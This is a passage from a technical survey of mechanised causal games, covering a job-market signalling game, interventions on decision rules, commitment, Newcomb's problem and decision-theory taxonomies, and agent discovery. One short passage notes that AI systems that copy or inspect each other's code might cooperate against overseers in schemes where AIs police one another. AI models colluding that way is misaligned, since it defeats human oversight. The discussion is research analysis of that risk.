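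The two kinds of relevance differ only in the third row. Knowing T blocks the path Θ_T → T → U1, so the first part of the test finds no open path. But the worker observes T, so the second part keeps the arrow. The arrow matters only if the share is 0 or 1. If nobody were lazy, for example, any plan for what to do if lazy would be a best response.

The firm's payoffs can influence the worker's rule indirectly, along the chain Θ_U2 → Π_D2 → Π_D1. There is no direct arrow from Θ_U2 to Π_D1 because a worker who knows the firm's rule does not also need to know the firm's payoffs.

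The mechanism variables also change what a reader can infer from the graph. In the original game graph, the worker's education d-separates temperament from the job offer. The mechanised graph has an additional path, T ← Θ_T → Π_D2 → D2, which education does not block. Someone who does not know how common hard-working people are could learn something about it from how readily the firm hires. Knowing the values of all the mechanisms blocks this path and restores the original independence.

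### The equilibria of the job-market game

Let *g* be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and *n* the probability that it hires someone without a degree. A degree raises the worker's expected payoff from employment by 5(*g* − *n*), and it costs 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. Hard-working people should therefore go to university if *g* − *n* exceeds 1/5, and lazy people if it exceeds 2/5. The firm should hire from a group if more than a third of its members are hard-working. We can find all the equilibria by considering each possible size of the gap *g* − *n*:

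- **Below 1/5.** Nobody goes. Half of the people without degrees are hard-working, so the firm hires them all and *n* = 1. It never meets a graduate, so *g* can be anything.
- **Exactly 1/5.** Lazy people stay away and hard-working people are indifferent. Some of them must go, because otherwise *n* would be 1 and *g* would have to be 1.2. All graduates are then hard-working, so *g* = 1 and *n* = 4/5. The firm is willing to hire only some of the people without degrees if exactly a third of them are hard-working, which means that half of all hard-working people go.
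- **Between 1/5 and 2/5.** Only hard-working people go, and all of them do. The firm then hires every graduate and nobody else, which makes the gap 1, so this case is impossible.
- **2/5 or more.** All hard-working people go, so at least half of the graduates are hard-working and *g* = 1. If any lazy people stayed away, the firm would reject everybody without a degree. The gap would then be 1, and the lazy people would want to go after all. So everybody goes, and *n* is at most 3/5.

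These are the three families of equilibria that Hammond and colleagues list:

| Worker's rule | Firm's rule | Worker's expected payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| never go | hire everybody without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 | 0.5 |
| go half of the time if hard-working, never if lazy | hire all graduates and 80% of the others | 4 | 0.5 |
| always go | hire all graduates, and others with any probability up to 60% | 3.5 | 0.5 |

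The firm's expected payoff is the same in all three, and equals what the firm would get by ignoring education and hiring everybody. The signal therefore lowers workers' payoffs without benefiting the firm.

### What a cycle means

In an acyclic causal model, we can calculate each variable from its causes, starting with the variables that have none. This is impossible when Π_D1 depends on Π_D2 and Π_D2 depends on Π_D1. A solution is then a policy profile that is consistent with every relation at once, much as the solution to simultaneous equations satisfies all of them. The cycle does not represent the worker and the firm adjusting to each other over time, and the model does not describe how they reach a solution.

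The job-market game has infinitely many solutions, but other games may have none. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If only deterministic rules are allowed, each player has a best response to everything the other might do, so both relations contain at least one rule for every setting. But in each of the four possible profiles, the loser could have won by switching, so no profile satisfies both relations. With randomised rules, the game has exactly one solution, in which both players choose by tossing a fair coin.

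A mechanised game therefore gives one answer to a question for each rational outcome. In the job-market game, the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5. If we then observe that the worker went to university, we can rule out the first family, where nobody goes. In the second family the worker must be hard-working and gets 4, and in the third the expected payoff is still 3.5.

Learning that the worker's *rule* is "always go" also eliminates the second family and leaves only 3.5. The worker takes the same action in both cases, but knowing the rule gives more information about which equilibrium the players are in.

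Because sets of answers can be awkward to use, Hammond and colleagues suggest asking what is true in every rational outcome, or reporting the highest and lowest values. For example, all graduates get jobs in every equilibrium where anybody goes to university. A modeller can also average over the outcomes by assigning each a probability, but this requires a reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another, which the best-response relation does not provide.

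### Other causal models with cycles

Causal models with cycles existed before mechanised games. In a cyclic structural causal model, the subject of *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016), variables can appear in one another's equations. Such models can also have one solution, none or many:

- x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x + 1 have the single solution x = y = 2.
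- x = y + 1 and y = x have no solution.
- x = y and y = x have infinitely many solutions.

Hammond and colleagues relate their rational outcomes to these solutions and base their definition of an intervention on the one for cyclic causal models. The main difference is that each variable in a cyclic structural model is a function of its causes, while a decision rule in a mechanised game only has to satisfy a relation. A mechanised game can therefore have multiple solutions without any cycle. If a drug neither helped nor harmed mild patients, a single doctor could treat any share of them, and each share would be a separate rational outcome.

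The paper classifies mechanised games with structural equations as a special case of relational causal models with cycles. Other researchers were developing that formalism at the same time, without reference to games.

The framework most similar to mechanised games, in the authors' view, is the settable system, which the economists Halbert White and Karim Chalak developed to represent optimization, equilibrium and learning. A settable system splits each variable that can be intervened on into a "response", the value that the rest of the system produces, and a "setting", the value to which other variables react. In the job-market game, the worker's response would depend on the setting of the firm's rule, and the firm's response on the setting of the worker's rule, so no variable would depend on itself, even indirectly.

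Settable systems also include the procedure by which agents choose their actions and, where there are several equilibria, the procedure that selects one, so they can give a single answer where a mechanised game gives a set of answers. But the modeller has to know the procedure. This may be realistic for a machine-learning system whose training algorithm is on record. An analyst who knows only that workers and firms pursue their own interests would have to invent a selection procedure, and the answer would depend on which one the analyst chose.

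### Mechanisms that are not independent

Many causal methods rely on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism in a system does not change the others (causal independence) and that learning about one gives no information about the others (probabilistic independence).

Hammond and colleagues note that game-theoretic models break both halves of this principle, because agents choose their rules in response to other mechanisms. If the doctors care about recovery, the better drug changes their prescribing rule. In the job-market game, an observer who learns that the firm hires 80% of people without degrees can infer that the players are in the second family of equilibria. Without having seen any workers, the observer then knows that half of the hard-working ones go to university.

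The usual methods still work for systems with agents as long as everybody keeps to the same rules. Each rational outcome comes with an ordinary Bayesian network, so the adjustment formula and the g-formula apply under their usual assumptions. Problems arise when an analyst predicts the effect of a change that the agents will respond to. For the better drug, an analyst who assumes independent mechanisms predicts 59% recovery instead of 67%.

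Combining data from several places carries a similar risk. If two hospitals use different versions of a drug, their doctors have probably adopted different prescribing rules in response. An analyst who knows only that the drugs differ might adjust for the difference in recovery rates and assume that everything else is the same.

A mechanised game keeps a weaker form of the principle. The decision rule may change, but the rationality relation stays the same, so a firm that maximizes profit today will still do so after its payoffs change. For a firm that reviews its hiring regularly, this is more plausible than assuming a fixed rule. It is less plausible where people follow habits or learn slowly, and a prediction based on best responses may then be less accurate than one that keeps the old rule.

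Researchers had already met the same problem in online advertising. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) develops methods for predicting how changes to an ad-placement system would affect its performance. The methods assume that the data come from repeated independent trials. This is manageable for all the auctions that one user sets off within half an hour. But over several weeks, users and advertisers respond to the system, and the paper describes modelling the accumulated effect of so many auctions as practically impossible.

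*Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) raises a related objection to causal graphs in such settings. The standard method assumes that manipulating one variable leaves the rest of the system stable, which may be implausible for a system in equilibrium.

The 2012 paper's solution is to assume that the publisher changes its settings so slowly that the system stays in equilibrium. It then uses data from that equilibrium to estimate how a very small change would have shifted it. This avoids modelling each advertiser's reasoning, but it works only if small changes have small effects. In the job-market game, some small changes have large effects. If the share of hard-working people falls from just above a third to just below, the worker's expected payoff drops from more than 3⅓ to less than ⅓, whichever equilibria the players are in before and after the change.

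## Changing an action and changing the rule behind it, 2022 to 2024

Suppose an official wants to find out what university is worth to a worker in the job-market game. The official could enrol one worker without telling the firm, or announce that every worker now has to enrol. The worker goes to university in both cases, but only the announcement lets the firm revise its hiring rule, which it adopted for applicants who choose for themselves.

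In a mechanised graph, these are interventions on different nodes. Enrolling the worker in secret is an object-level intervention on the action D1. It deletes the arrows into D1, including the one from the worker's rule Π_D1. The firm's rule Π_D2 has an incoming arrow from Π_D1 but none from D1, so it does not change. The announcement is a mechanism intervention on Π_D1. It deletes the arrows into Π_D1 but keeps those out of it, so the change reaches the firm's rule through Π_D1 → Π_D2.

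Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions. The modeller solves the original game and then alters it for a post-policy intervention, but alters the game before solving it for a pre-policy one. The names refer to what the agents know when they choose their rules, not to the order of play, since the firm moves after the worker in both cases.

Dawid had represented a soft intervention on a variable as a hard intervention on its parameter node. Hammond and colleagues describe the two as essentially equivalent when there is a single agent with sufficient recall. This is true if the agent has only one decision and the intervention replaces the rule for that decision. But the two differ in the better-drug example, even though the doctors are the only agents, because more patients recover if the doctors know about the improvement and change their rule.

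### Answers as sets

Since a game can have several rational outcomes, Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a question as a set. Writing π for a policy profile and x for the event of interest:

- After an observation z, the answer is the set of all values P^π(x | z), where π is a rational outcome that gives z a positive probability.
- After an intervention I, the answer is the set of all values P^π(x; I), where π is a rational outcome of the game after I. If I is purely object-level, these are the rational outcomes of the original game.

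The same definitions work for expected payoffs. In the job-market game, the worker's expected payoff depends on the question and on which of the three families of equilibria the players are in. Here *q* is the firm's probability of hiring a graduate in the first family, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and *n* is its probability of hiring somebody without a degree in the third, which is at most 0.6:

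| | Nobody goes | Half of the hard-working go | Everybody goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| We observe that the worker went | impossible | 4 | 3.5 |
| Somebody sends the worker, and the firm does not know | 5*q* − 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A fair lottery decides who goes, and the firm does not know | 1.75 + 2.5*q* | 3.75 | 1.75 + 2.5*n* |

The answer to the first question is {3.5, 4}. In the second family, choosing to go to university shows that a worker is hard-working, but being sent there reveals nothing about them. A worker who is sent is lazy with probability 1/2, so the average cost of the degree rises from 1 to 1.5.

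The answer to the second question is the whole interval from −1.5 to 3.5, because the equilibria allow any *q* from 0 to 1. Hammond and colleagues print only the endpoints, {−3/2, 7/2}, and Fox repeats this in his thesis. The two-value set would be right only if the firm had to either hire a graduate with certainty or reject one with certainty.

The interval is wide because the intervention creates a situation that never arises in the first family, and the best-response relation doesn't limit how the firm would treat a graduate there. Ruling out empty threats doesn't narrow the interval, because the game has no proper subgames. Assuming that a few workers enrol by mistake doesn't help either, because the firm should reject graduates if lazy people make this mistake more than twice as often as hard-working people, and hire them otherwise. To get a narrower answer, an analyst has to find out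 what the firm would do.

The uncertainty disappears once the firm knows how enrolment is decided. If everybody has to enrol, half of all graduates are hard-working, so the firm hires graduates and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5. If a fair lottery decides who enrols, having a degree is unrelated to temperament, so the firm hires everybody and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

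The lottery also shows how imposing a rule differs from observing it. No equilibrium of the game has workers enrolling at random regardless of temperament, so a query that conditions on *observing* this rule returns the empty set. Imposing the rule replaces the worker's rationality relation, so only the firm still has to play a best response, and the result is no longer empty.

### What stays the same in a counterfactual

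A counterfactual question combines an observation with an intervention that contradicts it. An example is how a worker who did not go to university would have fared by going. With an ordinary structural causal model, the analyst proceeds in three steps:

1. Use the observation to update the distribution of the background terms.
2. Apply the intervention.
3. Recalculate the outcome with the updated background terms.

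Hammond and colleagues extend this procedure to structural causal games, where every decision is a deterministic function of what the agent observes and a background term. They assume that each variable has its own background term, independent of the others. These assumptions do not determine how an agent's randomness carries over when its rule changes, or which equilibrium the players would have reached.

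A decision rule gives probabilities, but not the process that generates them. Suppose the firm hires 80% of applicants without degrees and has rejected one of them. Whether it would have hired this applicant under a rule that hires 90% depends on the process. If the hiring system draws one number between 0 and 1 for each applicant and hires when the number is below the threshold, this applicant's number was above 0.8, and the chance that it was below 0.9 is one half. If the system instead makes a fresh draw for every rule, the chance of being hired is 90%. Both systems produce the same hiring records, so this is one of Dawid's "goats", a question about the joint distribution of outcomes that data cannot settle.

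Hammond and colleagues choose the fresh draw. They give each agent a background term containing a separate, independent draw for every combination of rule and observation. The agent's decision copies the draw for the rule in use and the observation made. Its decision under one rule therefore gives no information about what it would have drawn under another. They consider this faithful to a behavioural policy, in which agents randomise separately each time, and propose it for cases where the analyst knows nothing about how the agent randomises.

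The assumption can have odd consequences. If the firm's hiring rate had been 81% instead of 80%, an applicant it actually hired would have had a 19% chance of rejection, even though the new rule is more generous. An analyst with access to the hiring system's code should model its actual random numbers instead.

An object-level intervention leaves all the rules as they were, so the choice of equilibrium raises no difficulty. After a mechanism intervention, some agents will choose new rules, and the analyst has to decide which old rules to keep. Hammond and colleagues consider two principles for this decision. The simplicity principle discards all the old rules and solves the altered game again, while the closest-possible-world principle keeps every rule that the intervention cannot affect.

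The simplicity principle can lose information about what a decision-maker did when several choices are equally good. Suppose a doctor is indifferent about treating mild patients, and records show that the doctor treats 30% of them. If the billing office, which the doctor ignores, had followed a different rule, the sensible answer is that the doctor would still have treated 30%. The closest-possible-world principle gives that answer, but the simplicity principle gives every share from 0 to 100%, because any of them is optimal for the doctor. Hammond and colleagues still use the simplicity principle in most of their paper because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work on cyclic models. They put an algorithm for the closest-possible-world principle in an appendix.

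The job-market game has a counterfactual of each kind. If the worker's rule had been "always go to university" instead of "never go", the firm would have responded by hiring all graduates, and the worker's payoff would have been 3.5 under either principle.

The next question is what payoff a worker who stayed away from university would have received if somebody had sent them without telling the firm. Hammond and colleagues again give only the value 3.5, but their definition allows others. If nobody goes to university, staying away is no evidence of whether a worker is lazy, and the payoff is 5*q* − 1.5, as before. If half of the hard-working people go, two thirds of those who stay away are lazy. A degree would cost those who stay away 5/3 on average, which leaves 10/3. The full set of answers is again the interval from −1.5 to 3.5.

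### Interventions that only some agents know about

A change may also be known to some agents and not to others. A worker may have a second job offer that the firm has not heard of, while the firm has a hiring quota that it keeps to itself. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, published in 2024, Manuj Mishra, James Fox and Michael Wooldridge allow each agent to see any subset of the interventions. They build all interventions from four primitive operations:

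1. Replace the distribution of an object-level variable, with new parents if needed.
2. Replace the value of a mechanism variable or, for a decision rule, the rationality relation that governs it.
3. Add an object-level variable.
4. Remove an object-level variable.

The first operation amounts to removing a variable and adding another in its place, but they list it separately for convenience.

They define an intervention broadly, as any function that maps the set of distributions from one game's rational outcomes to the set from another. They prove that the four primitives are sound, meaning that each is an intervention, and complete, meaning that every intervention is a combination of them. To prove completeness, they add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one and then attach the new rationality relations. The result is therefore much weaker than the completeness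 of the σ-calculus, since it guarantees that a modeller can describe any change but not that they can determine its effect from data.

A further theorem shows that, whichever agents see each intervention, there is a sequence of changes to the game in which each agent chooses its rule when the game matches that agent's beliefs about it. The sequence makes the changes that one agent sees, lets that agent choose, undoes the changes and then repeats these steps for the next agent. An intervention is pre-policy if every agent sees it and post-policy if none does.

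Mishra and colleagues also separate what an intervention changes from who knows about it. Hammond and colleagues had tied the two together, so that agents respond to interventions on mechanism variables but not to interventions on actions. Separating them lets Mishra and colleagues represent a publicly forced action or a secretly imposed new rule.

### Commitment

Their clearest example is a game from a 2010 paper by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. A leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, and neither sees the other's action. Each cell of the table lists the leader's payoff first.

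| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects top and chooses left. Top and left is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2. If the leader can instead commit to a rule in advance and tell the follower, the commitment is a mechanism intervention on the leader's rule, and the follower plays a best response to it.

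If the leader plays top with probability *p*, left is worth *p* to the follower and right is worth 2(1 − *p*). The follower chooses right when *p* is below two thirds, and the leader then gets 3 + *p*. At exactly two thirds the follower is indifferent, and Mishra and colleagues assume it still chooses right.

| Leader's rule | Follower's response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
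| no commitment | left | 2 | 1 |
| always bottom | right | 3 | 2 |
| top half of the time | right | 3.5 | 1 |
| top two thirds of the time | right | 11/3 | 2/3 |

If the leader commits to bottom, both players do better than in the equilibrium. But under the leader's best commitment, the follower does worse than if the leader had never committed.

Committing to bottom helps the leader only if the follower knows about the commitment. The leader plays bottom either way, and gets 3 if the follower knows. If the follower doesn't know, it chooses left as before and the leader gets 1. Mishra and colleagues say the leader gets 2 in this second case, but their payoff table gives 1.

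### Changing a game to get a desired result

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested agents to a chosen result. Mishra and colleagues use their primitives to design such rules, and they distinguish requirements on the graph from requirements on the outcome.

A designer might require the graph to make the firm's best hiring rule independent of the worker's rule, for any payoffs and probabilities. Dictating the firm's rule, for example by making it reject everybody, would achieve this, but mechanism design normally leaves agents free to choose. The designer can instead cut the paths that make the worker's rule relevant. Forcing everybody to go to university does this, because the worker's rule then no longer affects who has a degree. Hiding education from the firm by deleting the arrow D1 → D2 also works. Either change has to be public, since a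 firm unaware of it will keep the rule it chose for the old game.

Mishra and colleagues require that, after the change, a worker's chance of getting a job in every equilibrium be at least as high as in any equilibrium of the original game. The original game does not meet this standard. Everybody gets a job in the first and third families of equilibria, but in the second, a quarter of workers are graduates, who are certain to get a job, and the rest have an 80% chance. The overall chance in the second family is therefore 85%, although the paper gives 90%.

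Their solution is to move the game to "EffortVille", where everybody is hard-working. In every equilibrium, the firm then hires everyone it meets. Mishra and colleagues admit that a government could hardly change people's temperaments, but say it could change payoffs. A tax that raised the cost of university above 5 for everybody would also meet the requirement. Nobody would go to university, half of all applicants would be hard-working, and the firm would hire every applicant.

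In another example, a malicious designer deceives one player in a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each go to prison for one year if both cooperate and for two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total. The designer tells Alice that both will go free if both cooperate, then reverses the change before Bob chooses. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she is equally likely to act on either, while Bob defects, they serve 4.5 years in total on average, so the promised reward makes the combined outcome worse.

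But this result depends on a tie in the promised payoffs. If Bob cooperates, Alice goes free whether or not she cooperates. If he defects, she is better off defecting. So she would defect if she had any doubt that he would cooperate, and the deception would achieve nothing.

### Newcomb's problem

In the commitment game, the follower responds to the leader's rule without seeing the leader's action. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In it, a predictor responds to an agent's rule before the agent acts. The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box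 empty otherwise.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent the problem with three object-level variables, the agent's decision D, the prediction P and the payoff U. D and P both have arrows to U. The decision comes too late to cause the prediction, and changing the prediction would not change the decision, so no causal arrow connects D and P directly. The agent's decision rule connects them instead:

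Π_D → D and Π_D → Θ_P → P

Θ_P is the mechanism that produces the prediction. In the games of Hammond and colleagues, only decision rules can have causes, so the arrow into Θ_P would be allowed only if the predictor counted as another agent. Unlike in those games, D has a probability distribution from the start here, because the agent has beliefs about what it will do.

The expected payoff of each option depends on what the agent does with this graph.

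An agent that conditions on its act treats its own choice as evidence. The path D ← Π_D → Θ_P → P → U is open, so one-boxing indicates that the million is probably there. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

**Intervening on the act** deletes the arrow Π_D → D, so the choice carries no information about the prediction. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*.

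Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the prediction. The rule "one-box" is worth $990,000 and the rule "two-box" is worth $11,000.

Under evidential decision theory the agent conditions on the act, and under causal decision theory it intervenes on the act. Intervening on the rule gives the same numbers as conditioning on the act in this problem, but for a different reason. The rule affects what the predictor does, while the act is only a sign of what the predictor has done. With these prizes, one-boxing keeps its advantage as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

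### When the agent can see the million

In a variant called Transparent Newcomb, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the full box can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. The agent's choice no longer tells it anything about the contents, so conditioning on the act and intervening on it both favour taking both boxes.

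A rule now has to specify what to do when the second box is full and when it is empty. "Take both boxes whatever they contain" is worth $11,000. "Take only the second box if it is full, and both if it is empty" is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. An agent that accepts evidential or causal decision theory would choose the second rule if it could bind itself in advance.

To get this result without binding itself, the agent must both evaluate its rule instead of its act and ignore what it sees. If it compares rules but takes into account that the box is full, it already knows the prediction, which its rule can no longer affect, so taking both boxes is better again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the term "updateless" to "policy-selecting".

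Making the prediction depend on the decision rule also keeps the problem consistent. In some versions, the predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent will one-box, but the problem doesn't specify what the agent sees. An agent could then follow the rule "one-box if and only if the box is empty". It would take both boxes when the predictor fills the box and only one when the predictor leaves it empty, so the prediction would always be wrong. A graph of this problem would contain a cycle, because the decision and the prediction would depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the cycle by making the prediction depend on the rule, for example on what the rule prescribes when the box is full. This prediction can be right whatever rule the agent follows.

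### Two kinds of causation

Choosing a rule doesn't settle every such problem. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy running the same source code. Each gets one year in prison if both cooperate and two if both defect. Conditioning on the agent's act favours cooperation, because the copy will almost certainly do the same, while intervening on it favours defection, because the intervention doesn't change the copy's choice.

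The effect of an agent intervening on its decision rule depends on what the intervention changes. If it changes only the compiled program in one machine, the copy keeps its own program, and defecting is still better. If it changes what the source code compiles to wherever it runs, the copy's rule changes too, so the agent should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causation physical and the second logical.

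Functional decision theory uses the logical notion. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a causal decision theorist intervenes on a physical fact about how her body behaves, whereas a functional decision theorist intervenes on a logical fact about how her decision function behaves. Soares and Fallenstein had thought, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), that graphical models could plausibly capture such problems, but that it was not yet obvious how.

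MacDermott and colleagues treat functional decision theory as causal decision theory with two separate changes. It evaluates rules without conditioning on observations, and it uses logical causation. Separating these changes gives a taxonomy of six theories:

| Theory | Expected payoff that it maximizes | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evidential | E[U given D, observations] | one box | both | cooperate |
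| causal | E[U given do(D), observations] | both | both | defect |
| updateful functional | the same as causal, with logical causation | one box | both | cooperate |
| updateless evidential | E[U given Π_D] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| updateless causal | E[U given do(Π_D)] | one box | one box | defect |
| functional | the same as updateless causal, with logical causation | one box | one box | cooperate |

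To model updateful functional decision theory, the modeller reverses the arrow from Π_D to D, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule. MacDermott and colleagues believe nobody had described this variant before.

Scott Garrabrant had informally proposed three distinctions, which give eight combinations. Two of them were whether an agent reasons evidentially or causally, and whether it thinks of itself as a physical thing or as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues merge these two because they see no difference between the physical and algorithmic views for an agent that only conditions. For such an agent, evidence about what it will do here and now is also evidence about what similar agents do.

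Their interest in these problems comes from AI. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but others can copy or inspect an AI system's code. Some safety proposals have several AI systems police one another and depend on an equilibrium in which none of them cooperates with the rest. Systems that reason about a shared decision rule might still cooperate against their overseers.

### Objections

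The main objection to functional decision theory is that nobody can say how an agent would learn the effects of a logical intervention. Evidential decision theory only requires observing similar agents in the same situation. For causal decision theory, an experimenter could randomly assign acts to such agents, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignment. For the updateless causal version, the experimenter would assign rules instead. But no experiment changes what a piece of source code compiles to everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that functional decision theory needs a formal theory of logical causation, which does not yet exist.

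They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as a practical substitute. It gives the same answers in all three problems and requires only ordinary probabilities for rules and outcomes. In their view, it differs from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers think may be ill-defined.

A defender of causal decision theory can object to evaluating rules at all. Critics of two-boxing point out that one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers almost never do. The defender can answer that this shows only the benefit of having been the kind of agent that one-boxes. When the agent faces the boxes, the predictor has already acted, and taking both brings $1,000 more than taking one. In the transparent version, the updateless agent leaves behind $1,000 it can see, for the sake of a prediction it can no longer influence.

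The graph cannot settle this dispute, because it shows the results of intervening on D and on Π_D but not which intervention the agent should evaluate. The updateless side replies that an agent will do better on average if it acts as it would have wished to commit itself to act, even if it never had the chance to commit. The central disagreement is whether a rational choice is one that has the best effects from now on or one that belongs to the best rule.

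The result for Newcomb's problem also depends on the arrow Π_D → Θ_P. Suppose the predictor had based its prediction on the agent's upbringing, which also shaped the agent's rule. The modeller would then draw arrows from upbringing to Π_D and Θ_P, but none from Π_D to Θ_P. Conditioning on the act would still favour one-boxing if the predictor was as accurate as before. But intervening on the rule would not change the prediction, so an updateless causal agent would take both boxes.

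## Utility functions as nodes and terminal edges: mechanised structural causal models, 2022

In Newcomb's problem, the best rule depends on an arrow between two mechanism variables, and the modeller has to assume that arrow. In every game so far, the modeller has also decided in advance which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues tried to settle both questions by experiment. Their models have no labels for decisions or utilities. An experimenter finds out which mechanisms respond to which others, and uses the pattern of responses to identify which variables are decisions, which are utilities and which belong to the same agent. The method rests on the idea that an agent would change its decision rule if its actions had different effects.

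### A model without decision nodes

A mechanised structural causal model is a structural causal model whose variables come in pairs. Every object-level variable V has its own mechanism variable M_V, whose value determines how V depends on its object-level parents. The graph has three kinds of edge:

- Object-level edges run between object-level variables and never form a cycle.
- Functional edges run from each mechanism variable to its own object-level variable.
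- Mechanism edges run between mechanism variables and may form cycles.

No edge runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism variable.

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's payoff is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

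The object-level graph is D → X → U, where D is the mouse's choice, X its position and U its payoff. M_D is the mouse's decision rule. M_X is how the mouse's position depends on its choice, and the ice determines this relationship. M_U is how the payoff depends on the position, and the location of the cheese determines this one. The mouse's utility function is therefore the value of the node M_U, and an experimenter can change it by moving the cheese.

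In a mechanised structural causal model, any mechanism can have causes, because the modeller does not yet know which mechanisms are decision rules. Only decision rules could have causes in the earlier mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues. Each mechanism is also a function of its causes, whereas a rationality relation in those games could allow several decision rules for the same causes.

Kenton and colleagues write that a model with cycles may have no solution, one or several, like the equilibria of a game, but their appendix assumes exactly one under every intervention. The job-market game, for example, can have one solution or two, depending on how the firm breaks ties. The experiments below mostly avoid this problem because they fix every mechanism except the one whose response they measure.

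### What it means to measure or change a mechanism

We can't infer the mouse's decision rule from one choice, or how icy the floor is from one slip, so Kenton and colleagues interpret mechanisms through repetition. Suppose someone repeatedly puts the mouse in the same three squares, and the mouse can learn only from earlier rounds.

- To measure a mechanism, the experimenter waits until the mouse has stopped learning and then records many rounds. A thousand rounds would usually give the slip rate to within 3 percentage points. An exact value would take infinitely many.
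- To change a mechanism, the experimenter makes the same change in every round, so the mouse has time to adapt.
- To intervene on an object-level variable, the experimenter changes it in one round after learning has finished. The mouse cannot adapt to this change.

An appendix derives a mechanism edge from ordinary causes in this way. It uses a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms, X, and receives a reward, U. The derivation has three steps:

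1. Draw two rounds, with variables X₁, U₁, X₂ and U₂ and a mechanism for each. The program learns from its first choice and its first reward, so X₁ and U₁ both have arrows to its second policy, M_X₂.
2. Remove X₁ and U₁ from the graph. The path M_U₁ → U₁ → M_X₂ becomes a direct arrow, M_U₁ → M_X₂.
3. Merge the two policies into one node, M_X, and the two reward mechanisms into another, M_U. To observe M_X now means to observe the later policy, while to intervene on it means to set the policy in both rounds.

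The resulting graph has an edge X → U and a mechanism edge M_U → M_X. The mechanism edge represents learning in earlier rounds, so the reward does not influence the choice that precedes it.

Suppose arm A pays out 70% of the time and arm B 30%, and the program has many rounds in which to learn. If somebody swaps the two payout rates from the start, the program learns to choose B. If somebody swaps them only for the last round, it still chooses A and wins with probability 30%.

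The program's first policy influences its later one, because it determines which arm the program tries, but merging the nodes loses this influence. In the merged graph it would be an arrow from M_X to itself, which the models do not permit. Leaving it out is harmless if the program ends up with the same policy whatever policy it starts with. But a program that sticks with the first arm to pay out could settle on either arm, and M_U alone would not determine which.

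In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, one of the authors wrote that they should have highlighted this appendix more, because it shows how a repeated game separates object-level variables from mechanisms. Roman Leventov objected that people and other agents capable of reflection may change their policy in response to a single event. Other agents may also anticipate this change. The graph would then need arrows from object-level variables to mechanism variables.

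A modeller can often avoid such arrows by treating the event as one more observation. For example, a negotiator who turns hostile after an insult follows a single rule, "be friendly unless insulted". But this works only if the modeller knows beforehand which events could matter.

### Which edges are terminal

The ice and the cheese both affect which way the mouse should go. The ice matters only because it affects whether the mouse reaches the cheese, while the cheese matters for its own sake. To detect this difference, an experimenter has to cut variables off from their causes in a way the mouse can learn about.

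A structural mechanism intervention on V sets M_V to a value m that makes V independent of its object-level parents:

P(V | parents of V, do(M_V = m)) = P(V | do(M_V = m))

V may still be random. For example, the experimenter could make the floor so slippery that the mouse lands on each side half the time regardless of what it chooses, or carry it to the right-hand square every round.

A mechanism edge M_W → M_V is terminal if it passes two tests:

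1. M_V still responds to M_W under at least one set of structural mechanism interventions that cut W's children off from W. W then matters for its own sake and not only for its effects.
2. M_V does not respond to M_W under any structural mechanism interventions that cut V's children off from V. V then responds only for the sake of its effects.

For the mouse, let *p* be the probability of landing on the chosen side and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right pays *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and going left pays 1 minus this amount. Seven settings are enough to illustrate all the tests:

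| Setting | *p* | *q* | Going right pays | Going left pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| cheese mostly on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| mouse usually slips | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| position ignores choice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
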